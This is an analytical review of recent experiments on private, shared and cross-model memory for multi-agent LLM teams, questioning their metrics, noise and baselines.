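*Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) compared private and shared memory in such teams. Its tasks came from *MultiAgentBench* (Zhu, Du and colleagues, 2025), which gives every agent a role. Each team worked through 100 consecutive tasks in one field. In coding, the agents build software together. In research, agents with complementary backgrounds write a proposal, and in database work, five agents each investigate a different possible cause of a fault.

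### A memory of who knows what

Wu, Luo and colleagues built LLMA-Mem, which keeps three kinds of memory. The episodic memory records the agents' actions, the outcome and one to three lessons from each past task. After every five tasks, the system groups episodes with similar lessons, and a model writes a skill from any group that includes at least two successes. These skills form the procedural memory. The transactive memory records each agent's strengths and success rate, and which combinations of agents suit which tasks. The team consults it when dividing up the work.

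For a new task, an agent reads the three highest-ranked skills, or three episodes if no skill is relevant enough. An entry's rank depends on the sum of its similarity to the task and its record of success. In one skill from the coding runs, the first agent creates the program file before any planning, and the second then agrees on the division into modules and adds what is missing. This skill had succeeded 24 times and failed 22 times.

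Wu and colleagues measured the benefit of memory by cumulative gain, the running total of the team's score with memory minus its score without memory on each task. Differences of 2, 1 and −4 points on the first three tasks would give cumulative gains of 2, 3 and −1.

With DeepSeek-V3.2, the curve for LLMA-Mem stayed above zero for most of the sequence. It ended at 167.0 on coding and 321.8 on research, an average of 1.7 and 3.2 points per task. The curves for two earlier designs, MARBLE and A-Mem, had fallen well below zero by the end. MARBLE is the benchmark's own mixture of short-term, long-term and shared memory. In A-Mem, a memory agent keeps reorganising a network of linked notes. On coding, A-Mem lowered DeepSeek's task score from 58.7 to 49.7. The evidence against MARBLE is weaker, since its average score on research was 67.3, slightly above the 67.0 without memory.

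Half of each score measures the team's work, and the other half is a language model's rating of how well the agents communicated and planned. A team can get a high rating while achieving almost nothing. When Zhu and colleagues had agents build structures in Minecraft, Llama-3.1-70B scored 75.0 for coordination and 0.21 for the task. LLMA-Mem's largest reported improvement was with DeepSeek on research. It came entirely from the communication score, which rose from 58.5 to 65.6 while the task score fell from 75.5 to 75.1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did all the grading, including for teams that ran on the same model.

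LLMA-Mem raised the task score in nine of the twelve combinations of model and field, usually by less than three points. Each agent had a private memory in all of these runs.

### Private, shared and mixed memory

The direct comparison used one model, Qwen3-32B, on the coding tasks. With private memory, each agent reads and writes only its own store, while with shared memory all agents use one store. In the mixed version, each agent keeps its own episodes, but all agents share the skills and team statistics.

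| Memory | Task score | Communication score | Plain average of the two | Average of running means |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 49.24 | 44.23 | 46.7 | 48.01 |
| Private | 49.68 | 46.69 | 48.2 | 49.43 |
| Shared | 46.79 | 45.96 | 46.4 | 48.62 |
| Mixed | 46.52 | 40.32 | 43.4 | 46.92 |

Wu and colleagues attribute the advantage of private memory to roles. An agent that debugs code builds up lessons about debugging, and in a shared store the agent that plans the work may retrieve those lessons and apply them where they don't fit. This is plausible, but they don't trace any failure to a lesson from the wrong role. The sample skill above spells out what each agent should do, so a teammate could probably read it without confusion. Duplication could also explain the advantage. If several agents each record the same task in a shared store, an agent that retrieves three entries may get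 three accounts of one event.

The last column is the measure the paper relies on. It averages the running mean after task 1, the running mean after task 2, and so on up to task 100. Early tasks are part of every running mean, so they count far more than late ones. Out of T tasks, task i has the weight

wᵢ = (1/T) × (1/i + 1/(i+1) + … + 1/T).

With 100 tasks, the first has a weight of 5.2% and the last 0.01%. The first ten make up a third of the result, and the last fifty make up 16%. This is an odd way to measure learning, because the team has the least experience when it does the tasks that count most.

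The choice of measure affects the conclusions. Shared memory did slightly worse than no memory by the plain average, but slightly better by the paper's measure. The difference is clearer for Qwen3-next-80B on research, where memory raised the task score by 10.7 points and lowered the communication score by 1.9. The plain average therefore rose by 4.4 points, but the paper's measure fell by 0.6, probably because the improvement came late in the sequence.

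Noise could also explain the gap between private and shared memory, which is 0.8 points by the paper's measure. The results have no error bars. Because the weights are uneven, a result over 100 tasks is about as noisy as a plain average over 51. If scores on single tasks have a standard deviation of 10 points, each figure in the last column has a standard error of 1.4 points.

How often the system wrote new skills affected the score more than which agents could read them. With private memory, the score was 45.07 when the system wrote skills every 2 tasks, 49.43 every 5, 46.87 every 10 and 47.30 every 20. Only the 5-task interval beat the 48.01 scored without memory. Wu and colleagues tested shared and mixed memory only at that interval, and a store that several agents fill at once might work better with a different interval.

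### More agents or more experience

Wu and colleagues also ran teams of one, three, five and seven agents on 16 research tasks, all with LLMA-Mem.

| Average of running means | 1 agent | 3 agents | 5 agents | 7 agents | Tokens per task, 1 agent | Tokens per task, 7 agents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.78 | 58.96 | 62.57 | 62.21 | 53,549 | 344,323 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 49.01 | 54.48 | 57.76 | 58.79 | 41,205 | 274,360 |
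| Qwen3-next-80B | 35.59 | 34.47 | 43.27 | 55.05 | 44,251 | 275,234 |
| Qwen3-32B | 53.22 | 59.21 | 58.45 | 60.98 | 45,247 | 228,069 |

They conclude that a smaller team can overtake a larger one if it learns better from experience. Their main examples are Claude Sonnet 4.5, where five agents beat seven by 0.4 points, and Qwen3-32B, where three beat five by 0.8. The first of the 16 tasks makes up 21% of the result, and the first three, which run before the system has written any skills, make up 48%. Differences this small could easily come from how one or two early tasks went.

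The general rise with team size is also less impressive than it looks. Agents that send no messages get zero for half of the benchmark's communication score, so a lone agent can't score above 50 on it. The four lone agents scored between 40.7 and 49.6. For three of the four models, going from one agent to seven changed the task score by −0.6 to +1.3 points and used five to seven times as many tokens. The fourth model, Qwen3-next-80B, rose from 61.0 to 75.7.

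These results don't show whether experience helps a large team more than a small one, because that comparison would need a no-memory baseline for each team size. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that seven agents may be too few to reveal how memories interfere in larger groups.

The reported token savings are easier to accept, because LLMA-Mem gives agents short skills instead of long records. The paper reports reductions of up to 171.7% compared with MARBLE and A-Mem. A reduction can't exceed 100%, so this presumably means the other designs used up to 2.7 times as many tokens as LLMA-Mem.

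### Lessons that start private and become shared

A team could also keep each lesson private until it has proved useful. Yu, Fan and colleagues (2026) tried this in *CoMem*. They expected that if agents wrote freely to one store, it would fill with untested lessons that other agents would then copy, and the agents would lose their specialities.

After each task, a model turns every agent's own record into a few lessons and puts them in that agent's private store. If the agent doesn't retrieve a lesson for several tasks in a row, the system deletes it. A lesson m moves to the team's collective store when it meets two conditions:

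uses(m) ≥ 3 and R(m) ≥ R.

Here R(m) is the team's average score on tasks where the agent used the lesson, and R is the running average over all tasks. Suppose the team succeeds on 70% of tasks. A lesson with two successes in three uses averages 67% and stays private. If the fourth use succeeds, the lesson's average rises to 75% and the whole team can use it.

Each time agents retrieve a collective lesson, the system rates it again, based half on the task's outcome and half on a model's assessment of the lesson's usefulness. The system keeps a moving average of each lesson's ratings and removes lessons whose average falls too low. For each task, an agent retrieves three lessons from its private store and three from the collective one, after clustering removes near-duplicates from the collective candidates.

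Three successful uses are weak evidence that a lesson helps. On ALFWorld, one of the teams succeeded 79% of the time without memory, so a lesson with no effect would have about a 49% chance (0.79³) of three successes in its first three uses, which is enough for promotion. The outcome is also measured for the whole team, so a lesson can be credited with a success that came from another agent's work.

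Yu and colleagues compared CoMem with G-Memory, a shared store introduced by Zhang, Fu and colleagues in *G-Memory* (2025). It stores general lessons, past tasks and the agents' conversations in three linked layers. It finds similar past tasks, follows their links to the lessons and key exchanges, and selects what suits each agent's role. The tests used DeepSeek-V4-Flash in several team frameworks, including AutoGen and DyLAN. Besides ALFWorld, they covered PDDL, a set of long planning problems with strict rules for writing each action.

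| Memory | AutoGen, ALFWorld | AutoGen, PDDL | DyLAN, ALFWorld | DyLAN, PDDL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 79.10 | 69.52 | 80.60 | 67.78 |
| G-Memory | 72.39 | 72.05 | 71.64 | 59.53 |
| CoMem, private store only | 83.58 | 62.41 | 80.25 | 59.17 |
| CoMem, collective store only | 85.07 | 65.10 | 77.61 | 67.22 |
| CoMem, both stores | 88.81 | 74.44 | 87.31 | 69.50 |

CoMem scored higher than the no-memory baseline by an average of 8.02 points on ALFWorld and 4.70 on PDDL across four frameworks. G-Memory scored lower than the baseline in five of the eight combinations of framework and benchmark, by as much as 13.4 points.

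In the middle rows, the collective store alone beat the private stores alone in three of the four columns, even though this version added every lesson to it without a trial period. These results don't support a simple preference for private memory, but Yu and colleagues conclude that the private layer is the slightly stronger safeguard. On PDDL, each kind of store alone did worse than no memory, but the two together did better. They may complement each other, but such a large reversal may also reflect noise or tuning.

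CoMem's PDDL result depends on its settings. With AutoGen, it scored 74.44 when the system deleted private lessons after five tasks without use, but 66.21 with a limit of three and 67.33 with a limit of eight, both below the 69.52 AutoGen scored without memory. The main results use the best limit for each benchmark. However, retrieving five lessons from each store instead of three would have raised the score to 80.40, so CoMem didn't choose every setting to maximize the score.

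G-Memory also fails only in some tests. When Zhang and colleagues tested it with GPT-4o-mini, it raised AutoGen's ALFWorld score from 77.61 without memory to 88.81, and DyLAN's PDDL score from 11.62 to 18.95. Another team, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026, *SEPM*), reran G-Memory with GPT-5-mini, and it again beat no memory. AutoGen's score rose from 12.44 to 30.30 on WebArena's website tasks and from 41.67 to 50.00 on OfficeBench's office tasks.

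Liu and colleagues' own shared store scored higher still, at 38.30 and 54.67. It records which steps depend on which, so that an agent putting away a cup waits for another agent to confirm that it is clean. When the researchers replaced these links with plain text, AutoGen's scores fell by 8 to 17 points on the three benchmarks tested. Shared skills can therefore fail in a team because they omit how the agents' steps depend on each other, even if each step suits the agent that reads it.

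The case for sharing is stronger where agents work independently. In *Who Remembers What?*, Wang, Unal and colleagues (2026) gave five simulated users access to seven agents, with many tasks recurring over three rounds. Compared with no memory, separate memories for each pairing of user and agent raised the pass rate by 4.3 points, a single common store raised it by 11.5, and a system that decided who should see each lesson raised it by 16.3. The common store drew on the runs of all 35 pairings, whereas each separate memory drew on only one, so comparing the two measures what an agent gains by joining a group.

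### Sharing while the task is still running

Agents can also share unfinished work on a task. Studying this doesn't test whether experience accumulates, but it allows a cleaner comparison of private and shared information. *COMEMBENCH* (Zhao, Kong and colleagues, 2026) kept the agents, tools and instructions the same and changed only the agents' access to one another's records. Agents always received the results they needed from earlier steps. Also giving them everyone's full records raised the success rate on programming workflows from 0% to 16%.

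The same change made agents easier to mislead in programming but harder to mislead in document retrieval. Zhao and colleagues slipped one misplaced record into an agent's input, such as an outdated version or a result from another branch of the work. With private records, agents still succeeded on 89.4% of the programming steps they could otherwise complete, compared with 71.9% with full sharing. In document retrieval, sharing raised resistance to the misplaced record from 60.9% to 80.6%.

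*Learning to Share* (Fioresi, Kulkarni and colleagues, February 2026) trained a small controller model to decide what agent teams should share. Three teams attempt the same task in parallel, and another model combines their answers. After each step, the controller decides whether to put the result in a common store, where the other teams see a one-sentence summary and can open the full result. Training rewarded the controller for a correct final answer and for each stored step that a team had used, and penalized it slightly for sharing, to discourage it from storing everything. The agents' own weights didn't change.

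| GPT-5.1, three teams | AssistantBench score | Time per task | GAIA score | Time per task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No sharing | 24.0 | 1,389 s | 47.9 | 1,005 s |
| Share everything | 23.0 | 784 s | 44.2 | 967 s |
| A prompted model decides | 25.7 | 856 s | 45.8 | 853 s |
| The trained controller decides | 26.7 | 882 s | 49.1 | 792 s |

AssistantBench consists of web research tasks, and GAIA consists of questions that take many steps and tools to answer. The trained controller beat indiscriminate sharing on both, and it beat no sharing while taking less time. On GAIA's 165 questions, it answered about eight more correctly than indiscriminate sharing did and only two more than no sharing did, so the time saved is firmer evidence than the gain in accuracy. With the weaker Qwen3-32B, it beat no sharing by 5.6 points on both benchmarks.

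The controller stored 85% of steps on AssistantBench, while the prompted model stored 44%. Leaving out a small share of the steps may be enough if they are the right ones. Fioresi and colleagues also tried different numbers of teams on GAIA without retraining the controller. Its lead over no sharing was 5.5 points with two teams, 6.2 with five and 6.7 with ten. But its score peaked at 31.6 with five teams and fell to 29.1 with ten, while the time per task doubled.

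## Passing experience between different models and users

In most of the team experiments, every agent ran on the same model and worked on the same task. Agents can also share experience when they have only the type of task in common, as when a company runs several models for hundreds of employees. The agent that wrote an entry may then be much stronger or weaker than the one reading it, or may serve a user with different wishes.

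### One store for 34 models

*Multi-Agent Transactive Memory* (Kim, He and colleagues, 2026) tested a shared store with 34 models, ranging from Llama-3.2-3B to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The store holds only successful runs, cut into short overlapping pieces. Each piece contains five steps, indexed by the task, the five steps before them and what the agent saw at that moment. An agent that has just found a potato in the fridge can look up what others did next at that point. Before each step, a model decides whether to search, and the agent reads one piece at a time.

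The most similar piece isn't always the most useful, so the researchers also trained small ranking models to reorder the 20 closest matches. To produce the training data, they ran agents on practice tasks with and without a piece and recorded the difference in score. The ranking models' inputs also include who wrote the piece and who is about to read it. The agents receive no training.

| | ALFWorld success | ALFWorld steps | WebArena success | WebArena steps |
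| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No store | 47.1% | 11.8 | 18.2% | 22.0 |
| Most similar piece | 55.1% | 11.2 | 20.5% | 20.3 |
| Best of three ranking models | 64.3% | 10.3 | 20.5% | 19.9 |

On ALFWorld, the best ranking model let the agents solve about 47 more of the 274 test tasks. On WebArena, the gain was only two tasks out of 88, and there was no gain with one of the other ranking models.

These results show that agents can use runs by other models, but not that a shared store beats a private one, because no agent had a store of only its own successes.

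When Kim and colleagues let GPT-OSS 20B retrieve successful runs at the exact test task, its score rose from 20.0% to 40.4% on WebArena's website tasks but only from 34.3% to 38.7% on ALFWorld's household tasks. On ALFWorld, runs at similar tasks already provided most of the benefit, and agents succeeded 59.9% of the time even when they could retrieve only runs at other types of household task.

### Whether it matters who contributed

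Qwen3-32B, GPT-OSS 20B and an older model trained specially for the benchmark wrote 98.6% of the ALFWorld store. The other 31 contributors wrote 1.4%, but 31.8% of the pieces agents retrieved came from them. A small contribution can evidently be relevant, though nobody tested the store without those 31 contributors' pieces.

Kim and colleagues also checked whether agents gained more from stronger contributors. For each pair of writer and reader, they compared the reader's success with that writer's pieces to its success without a store. On ALFWorld, the correlation between this gain and the writer's advantage in general ability was not reliably different from zero (0.04 with plain similarity search and 0.09 with the best ranking model).

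That is weak evidence that strength doesn't matter, because the measurements are noisy. Each model attempted only about 40 ALFWorld tasks across the five runs, so its success rate has a standard error of about 8 points, and dividing those tasks among writers increases the error. The paper also describes the benefits as spread across the population, but with plain similarity search only 51% of pairs showed any gain.

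In a separate test, the researchers shrank the store to between 10% and 75% of its full size while keeping the same mix of contributors. ALFWorld success rose with every increase in size. WebArena success dipped at half size, then reached its highest value, 20.9%, with the full store. They never varied the number of contributors, so this is evidence that more experience helps but doesn't measure the effect of adding contributors.

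### When a lesson carries its writer's habits

A command such as "open fridge 1" works for any model that types it, but the usefulness of advice about how to reason may depend more on which model reads it. In *MemCollab*, Chang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5-32B draw lessons from its own solutions to mathematics and coding problems, then gave those lessons to two smaller models. The tests included HumanEval, a set of 164 Python exercises, and GSM8K, a set of school word problems.

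| Reader and test | No memory | Its own lessons | The 32B model's lessons | Lessons from comparing the two models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 52.2% | 60.0% | 50.6% | 67.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 42.7% | 42.7% | 34.1% | 74.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, average of four tests | 57.1% | 59.8% | 55.0% | 71.6% |
| Llama-3-8B, MATH-500 | 27.4% | 29.2% | 18.8% | 42.4% |
| Llama-3-8B, GSM8K | 73.0% | 63.2% | 56.6% | 74.4% |
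| Llama-3-8B, average of four tests | 41.7% | 45.6% | 36.3% | 53.9% |

On average, both small models did better with their own lessons than with those of a much stronger model, and the stronger model's lessons made them perform worse than they did with no memory. Chang and colleagues' explanation is that a lesson mixes what the problem requires with how the model that wrote it tends to work. For instance, a large model might solve a counting problem with an algebraic shortcut and recommend it. A small model that tries the shortcut may fail to carry it out, when listing the cases would have worked.

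The harm is clearest for Llama. Qwen2.5-7B lost only 1.6 points on MATH-500, and its larger loss on HumanEval is less certain because its scores without memory had a standard deviation of 5.3 points across repeats. Habits can't explain all of the harm, since Llama lost almost ten points on GSM8K with lessons from its own solutions.

### Comparing two attempts at the same problem

The last column of the table shows the results of the repair. Both models attempt the same problem, and the system treats the stronger model's attempt as the better one unless only the weaker model's attempt is correct. A model then compares the attempts and writes a rule about what to do and what to avoid. In one example, the poorer attempt at a probability problem assumed that dependent events were independent, while the better one worked through the cases, so the rule recommends working through the cases.

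The two models attempt the same problem but have different habits, so comparing their attempts should show what made the difference between success and failure. The system labels each rule with the type of problem and the two models. An agent reads only rules from comparisons it took part in.

The gains are large, but the explanation for them is only partly convincing. On MBPP, another set of Python problems, the rules raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 47.9% to 57.6%. When Chang and colleagues swapped the better and worse attempts before writing the rules, the score still rose to 52.9%. If the contrast between attempts were all that mattered, the reversed rules should have lowered the score.

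The second model wasn't always necessary. Using rules drawn from comparing two of its own attempts, Qwen2.5-7B scored 73.3% on HumanEval, two problems short of the result with both models. The second model mattered more on MATH-500, where Qwen2.5-7B scored 67.0% with it and 58.4% without it.

Adding attempts from a third model, Llama, to the pool made little difference. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-7B went from 67.0% to 66.8%, a loss of one question, and Qwen2.5-32B went from 73.8% to 75.0%, a gain of six. The added attempts did no meaningful harm, perhaps because each agent still skipped the rules that came from other models' comparisons.

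### Two systems that take turns on one bank

*EpiCon* (Zeng, Hua and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of compounding across contributors. Its contributors all used the same model, Qwen3.8-27B, but ran it in two different harnesses, Codex and DeepSeek-Harness. A harness is the software that runs a model's tools and steers it through a task.

One harness built a bank of lessons from 1,000 questions about images, such as scanned documents, charts and transit maps. The other harness then used the bank and added lessons from another 1,000 questions. The first harness then answered 4,388 new questions, once with its original bank and once with the extended one. Two small trained models filed and retrieved the lessons, while the weights of the model answering the questions stayed fixed.

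| Benchmark | Codex, original bank | Codex, extended bank | DeepSeek-Harness, original bank | DeepSeek-Harness, extended bank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DocVQA2026 | 18.6 | 18.6 | 18.6 | 20.0 |
| MP-DocVQA | 66.1 | 80.3 | 81.8 | 82.7 |
| ParseBench | 63.4 | 58.9 | 52.3 | 65.9 |
| Vision2Code | 59.9 | 61.3 | 56.9 | 58.7 |
| Omni-I2C | 71.4 | 70.9 | 63.5 | 69.2 |
| ChartMimic | 75.2 | 76.7 | 65.2 | 72.1 |
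| MATH-Vision | 45.2 | 45.4 | 56.6 | 53.4 |
| WeMath | 84.2 | 88.4 | 92.2 | 91.2 |
| WorldBench | 52.4 | 55.2 | 57.4 | 57.6 |
| ReasonMap | 38.3 | 40.1 | 23.5 | 29.6 |
| BabyVision | 14.3 | 16.8 | 19.3 | 22.3 |
| Average | 53.5 | 55.7 | 53.4 | 56.6 |

The first 1,000 questions added 4.9 points over no memory for Codex and 3.0 for DeepSeek-Harness. The second 1,000 added a further 2.1 and 3.2 points, measured on a slightly smaller set of test questions. The gain therefore more than halved for Codex and held steady for DeepSeek-Harness. With only two steps in each direction, the experiment can't show more than this about the shape of the curve.

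Codex's average gain is also less impressive than it looks, because 60% of it comes from one benchmark, MP-DocVQA. Codex scored 79.5 there without any memory, its original memory bank lowered the score to 66.1, and the extension recovered most of the lost points. The average gain on the other ten benchmarks was 0.9 points.

The comparison lacks a control in which Codex works through the second 1,000 questions itself, so the gains could come from having more lessons, regardless of which model wrote them. Zeng and colleagues therefore say the comparison measures the overall effect of expanding the bank.

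In another experiment, DeepSeek-Harness used only Codex's bank and scored 65.7 on ParseBench, almost the same as its 65.9 with the extended bank. With only the lessons from its own 1,000 questions, it had scored 52.3. On this benchmark, Codex's lessons seem to have been better, and having more lessons probably mattered little.

All four declines were in the harness that scored higher on that benchmark without memory: Codex on ParseBench and Omni-I2C, and DeepSeek-Harness on MATH-Vision and WeMath. Perhaps the weaker partner's lessons displaced better ones. The results have no error bars, and a drop as small as the 0.5 points on Omni-I2C could easily be chance, but the pattern is some reason to think that a contributor's strength may matter.

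### Two, four and eight agents

Agent KB (Tang, Qin and colleagues, 2025) was an earlier attempt to combine trajectories from different agent frameworks in one knowledge base. Two later teams used it as a baseline, with mixed results. In Zeng and colleagues' tests, agents using it scored on average 0.5 to 3.6 points lower than agents with no memory, in all four combinations of harness and model. In *XferAgent*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) found that it lowered GPT-5.6 Luna's score on 301 GAIA questions from 48.2% to 46.5%, but raised Qwen3.8-27B's ALFWorld score from 84.7% to 88.3%. Both teams were promoting rival methods, so they may not have got the best possible results from Agent KB.

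XferAgent gives each agent its own network of lessons as well as access to a shared one. It ranks the shared lessons partly by how well other agents did on tasks after reading them. On the same GAIA questions it reached 52.2%, and on ALFWorld 88.7%, one task ahead of Agent KB. With only shared lessons, the GAIA score was 50.8%, and with only the agent's own it was 46.8%, so the shared ones apparently did more of the work. (The paper draws the opposite conclusion from these figures.)

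Li and colleagues also varied the number of agents, which few others have done. Each agent learned from 20 questions, and the researchers then tested the agents on 60 others.

| Agents | Runs contributed | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 40 | 40.4% |
| 4 | 80 | 47.2% |
| 8 | 160 | 55.0% |

The score rose by 6.8 points with the first doubling and 7.8 with the second. Each added run contributed less on average in the second doubling, but the curve shows no sign of a plateau. The number of agents and the amount of experience doubled together, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the two effects.

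A few answers can also shift the numbers substantially. The average weights three difficulty levels equally, and the hardest has only 13 questions, so two more correct answers there account for about a third of the total rise. In a separate test on 45 questions, the team changed two settings that turned out not to affect which lessons the agents read, but accuracy still moved by up to 11 points.

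### Sharing procedures but not preferences

Sharing between users adds a further difficulty, because a good procedure may include someone else's preferences. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes ShareMem, which separates procedures from preferences. For example, a shared entry might tell an agent to check the user's naming convention before writing code. The agent then looks up the convention in a store that belongs to its own user.

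This experiment, unlike the SkillClaw one, includes agents that learn only from their own user's history. Across four models, sharing experience raised the percentage of correct steps on recorded web tasks by 2.4 to 4.1 points compared with those agents. It added 1.3 to 2.5 points on a benchmark of personal services, such as deliveries and travel, and 0.2 to 2.9 points on MemoryCode, where agents must remember a user's coding rules.

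The web test was close to a best case for sharing. Hu and colleagues gave all the examples from a website to one simulated user and the test tasks on that site to another, so no user had relevant experience of its own. They then redistributed the same examples among the 20 users.

| Test tasks for which the user had experience of the site | Gain from sharing |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | +4.1 points |
| 50% | +1.3 points |
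| 99% | −0.1 points |

Sharing experience helped only where there were gaps to fill. This is probably the cleanest result on pooling in this group of experiments, because the tasks and the total amount of experience stayed the same.

The examples were also human demonstrations. When the researchers replaced them with unfiltered runs by the agent itself, the advantage of sharing shrank from 4.7 points to 0.3. In another test, agents started with empty stores and kept only runs above a quality threshold. Sharing added 0.7 points with the loosest threshold and 3.1 with the strictest. With the strictest threshold, agents that didn't share had only about one stored run per user, so they had much more to gain from other users' runs.

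### A shared pool with one entry

ShareMem can also revise its shared pool as it grows, by merging a new procedure into an old one or deleting entries. On three sets of MemoryCode dialogues, Hu and colleagues compared it with an append-only version that keeps everything except exact duplicates.

| Dialogues | Entries in the revised pool | Score | Entries in the append-only pool | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
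| First set | 40 | 69.3 | 462 | 62.7 |
| Second set | 17 | 66.9 | 467 | 65.7 |
| Third set | 1 | 71.7 | 493 | 68.6 |

The highest score came with a shared pool of one entry. In the append-only pools, an average of seven to nine entries had mostly the same wording and competed for the five places in the prompt.

This result seems to contradict Zhang, Lin and colleagues' finding that repeated rewriting makes lessons worse, but the comparison changes more than the size of the pool. The append-only version also wrote new entries without access to the old ones, and it changed the users' private stores. The experiment also did not include plain records of runs, which did best in many of the tests of rewriting.

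Hu and colleagues also found that adding procedures to an agent that already had its user's preferences raised its MemoryCode score by 9.5 points. They caution against attributing this gain to sharing, because the added procedures were both private and shared. The main results can be used to divide the gain roughly. Private procedures raised the score from 59.8 to 66.4, and sharing raised it to 69.3, so sharing accounts for less than a third of the gain.

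In both benchmarks with preferences, each of the four models had a lower average score when it could also read other users' preferences, even though the system labelled whose they were and instructed agents not to treat them as binding. An audit of failed tasks found that agents had wrongly applied another user's preference in about 3.4% of them, and in 10.7% of Gemma 4's failed coding tasks.

### Experience from a stronger model

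A stronger model's experience can also help a weaker one. In *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a main agent divides a task among subagents that it creates as needed. The researchers had GPT-5.4 act as the main agent, then extracted workflows, short tips and notes on which subagent models were good at what. They gave this material to four other models on four tasks. Scores rose in 14 of the 16 cases and fell by less than a point in the other two. On a task that involves searching the web and filling in a large table, for example, Claude Haiku 4.5's score rose from 19.05 to 23.60.

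The notes on subagents may explain why this worked better than the 32B model's mathematics lessons. A fact such as "this model is poor at reading logs" is useful to any main agent, however that agent tends to work. When Gao and colleagues removed one kind of material at a time from GPT-5.4's own prompt, removing these notes lowered its score by 2.5 points on average, compared with 1.8 for the tips and 1.2 for the workflows. But the material came from runs on the benchmark itself, with only 50 examples per task, so the models may have benefited from practice on the same examples used to test them.

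## Accumulated experience when the tasks change

An agent may spend one month querying a racing database and the next booking flights. It should retain what it learned in the first month without letting that interfere with the new work. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* with four streams of tasks, in which the type of task changes after every 50 tasks.

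| Stream | Blocks of 50 tasks, in order | What changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Topic | Databases on Formula 1, a coding community and thrombosis | The subject |
| Workflow | Requests with missing details, then complete requests | The right procedure |
| Domain | Science experiments, complete requests, the Formula 1 database | The environment and the tools |
| Compound | Coding database, Formula 1 database, incomplete requests, complete requests | Each of these in turn |

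The database questions come from BIRD, a benchmark where the agent answers by writing a query. The requests come from BFCL, where the agent calls functions in simulated services such as a travel-booking site, and the experiments come from ScienceWorld. The agent ran on Gemini 3.6 Flash. After each task it found out only whether it had succeeded, and it got no warning that the tasks would change. After each block, the researchers froze what the agent had learned and tested the agent on held-out tasks from every group in the stream, including groups it hadn't seen yet.

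### Three places to keep experience

The three methods they tested keep experience in different places. ReasoningBank keeps it in a store of lessons. In the original version, described in *REASONINGBANK* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025), a model judges whether each run succeeded and writes lessons from both successes and failures. This raised the success rate on WebArena's website tasks by 4.6 to 8.3 percentage points across three models. In the changing streams, the agent read only the entry most similar to its current task.

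GEPA rewrites a strategy section that the agent reads in its prompt on every task, with no store to search. Meta-Harness has a coding agent edit a whole workspace, including the prompt, memory files, skills and the program that runs the agent. Meta-Harness keeps an edit only if it raises the score on the current kind of task.

The figures below are percentage-point differences from the unmodified agent, averaged over the four streams. The two loss rows average the results for each group and count only decreases.

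| | ReasoningBank | GEPA | Meta-Harness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gain on each group just after its own block | 3.3 | 6.2 | 2.2 |
| Later loss on groups already learned | 1.3 | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Loss on groups not yet met | 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Gain over all groups at the end | 2.5 | 3.7 | 1.4 |

Of the three methods, GEPA learned the most and lost the most, but still finished ahead. All three ended 0.8 to 6.2 points above the unmodified agent on the workflow, domain and compound streams. On the topic stream, they ended between 1.7 points below it and 0.3 points above it.

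Chen, Huang and colleagues conclude that current methods trade stability for plasticity, meaning that the better a method learns the current tasks, the more it harms performance on the others. Part of this trade-off comes from how it is measured. The loss on earlier tasks is measured from the score just after their block, so a score that is high by chance at that point makes a method look both quicker to learn and quicker to forget. And since rises don't offset falls, noise can only increase the measured losses. The unmodified agent's score on complete requests varied from 77.1% to 79.2% between streams, so I would not read much into a loss of two points, though some of the losses were far larger.

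These methods don't always help, even when the set of test tasks stays fixed. *EvoAgentBench* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested three methods on a fixed set of new tasks: ReasoningBank, GEPA and one that retrieves past cases. Each task was chosen to share a useful procedure with at least one training task. None of the methods improved results in every setting.

### When to ask and when to act

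The workflow stream produced the largest loss. In one block, for example, a user might ask for a flight to Rome on Friday without saying where from, so the agent should ask. In the next block, every request includes the departure city and the benchmark penalises unnecessary questions, so the agent should book straight away.

| Change from the unmodified agent | Incomplete requests, after the first block | Incomplete requests, after the second block | Complete requests, after the second block |
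| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReasoningBank | +12.5 | +4.5 | +4.5 |
| GEPA | +15.5 | +2.5 | +6.5 |
| Meta-Harness | +9.5 | +11.5 | −2.0 |

During the first block, GEPA's prompt gained advice to ask for missing details, and the agent asked in 29.8% of its attempts at incomplete requests, up from around 5%. During the second block, GEPA rewrote this advice as an instruction to act directly. The agent then asked in 11.2% of attempts and lost 13 of the 15.5 points it had gained.

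ReasoningBank lost eight points even though it deleted nothing. The agent often didn't see the old lessons, because an incomplete request, such as one for a flight to Rome, looks almost exactly like a complete one. On ReasoningBank's similarity scale, where 1 is a perfect match, the closest stored request scored about 0.84 on average, whether it was from the same group (complete or incomplete) or the other. By the end, 52% of incomplete requests brought up a lesson from a complete request. Requiring a minimum similarity wouldn't help, because the wrong lesson matches as well as the right one.

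Meta-Harness kept its gain from the first block mainly because its test rejected at least half of the proposed edits. Those rejections also prevented it from learning anything useful from the second block.

The two blocks don't really conflict, though, because "ask if a detail is missing, otherwise act" is right for both. GEPA seems to have come close to such a rule in the compound stream, which ends with the same two blocks. There it kept 12 of the 14 points it had gained on incomplete requests and gained 5 on complete ones. So a shared prompt can keep the earlier procedure, but a lot may depend on how the model happens to word the new rule. In the same stream, one accepted edit to Meta-Harness's prompt, memory and skill files replaced the advice to ask in all three, and its score on incomplete requests fell by 10.2 points.

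### Interference between unrelated tasks

A rule in a shared prompt also affects tasks the agent hasn't seen before. After the two database blocks of the compound stream, GEPA's prompt included instructions to explore the data and test commands before answering. On incomplete requests, these instructions made the agent more likely to look things up when it should have asked the user. Before any practice on such requests, it scored 6.8 points lower than the unmodified agent.

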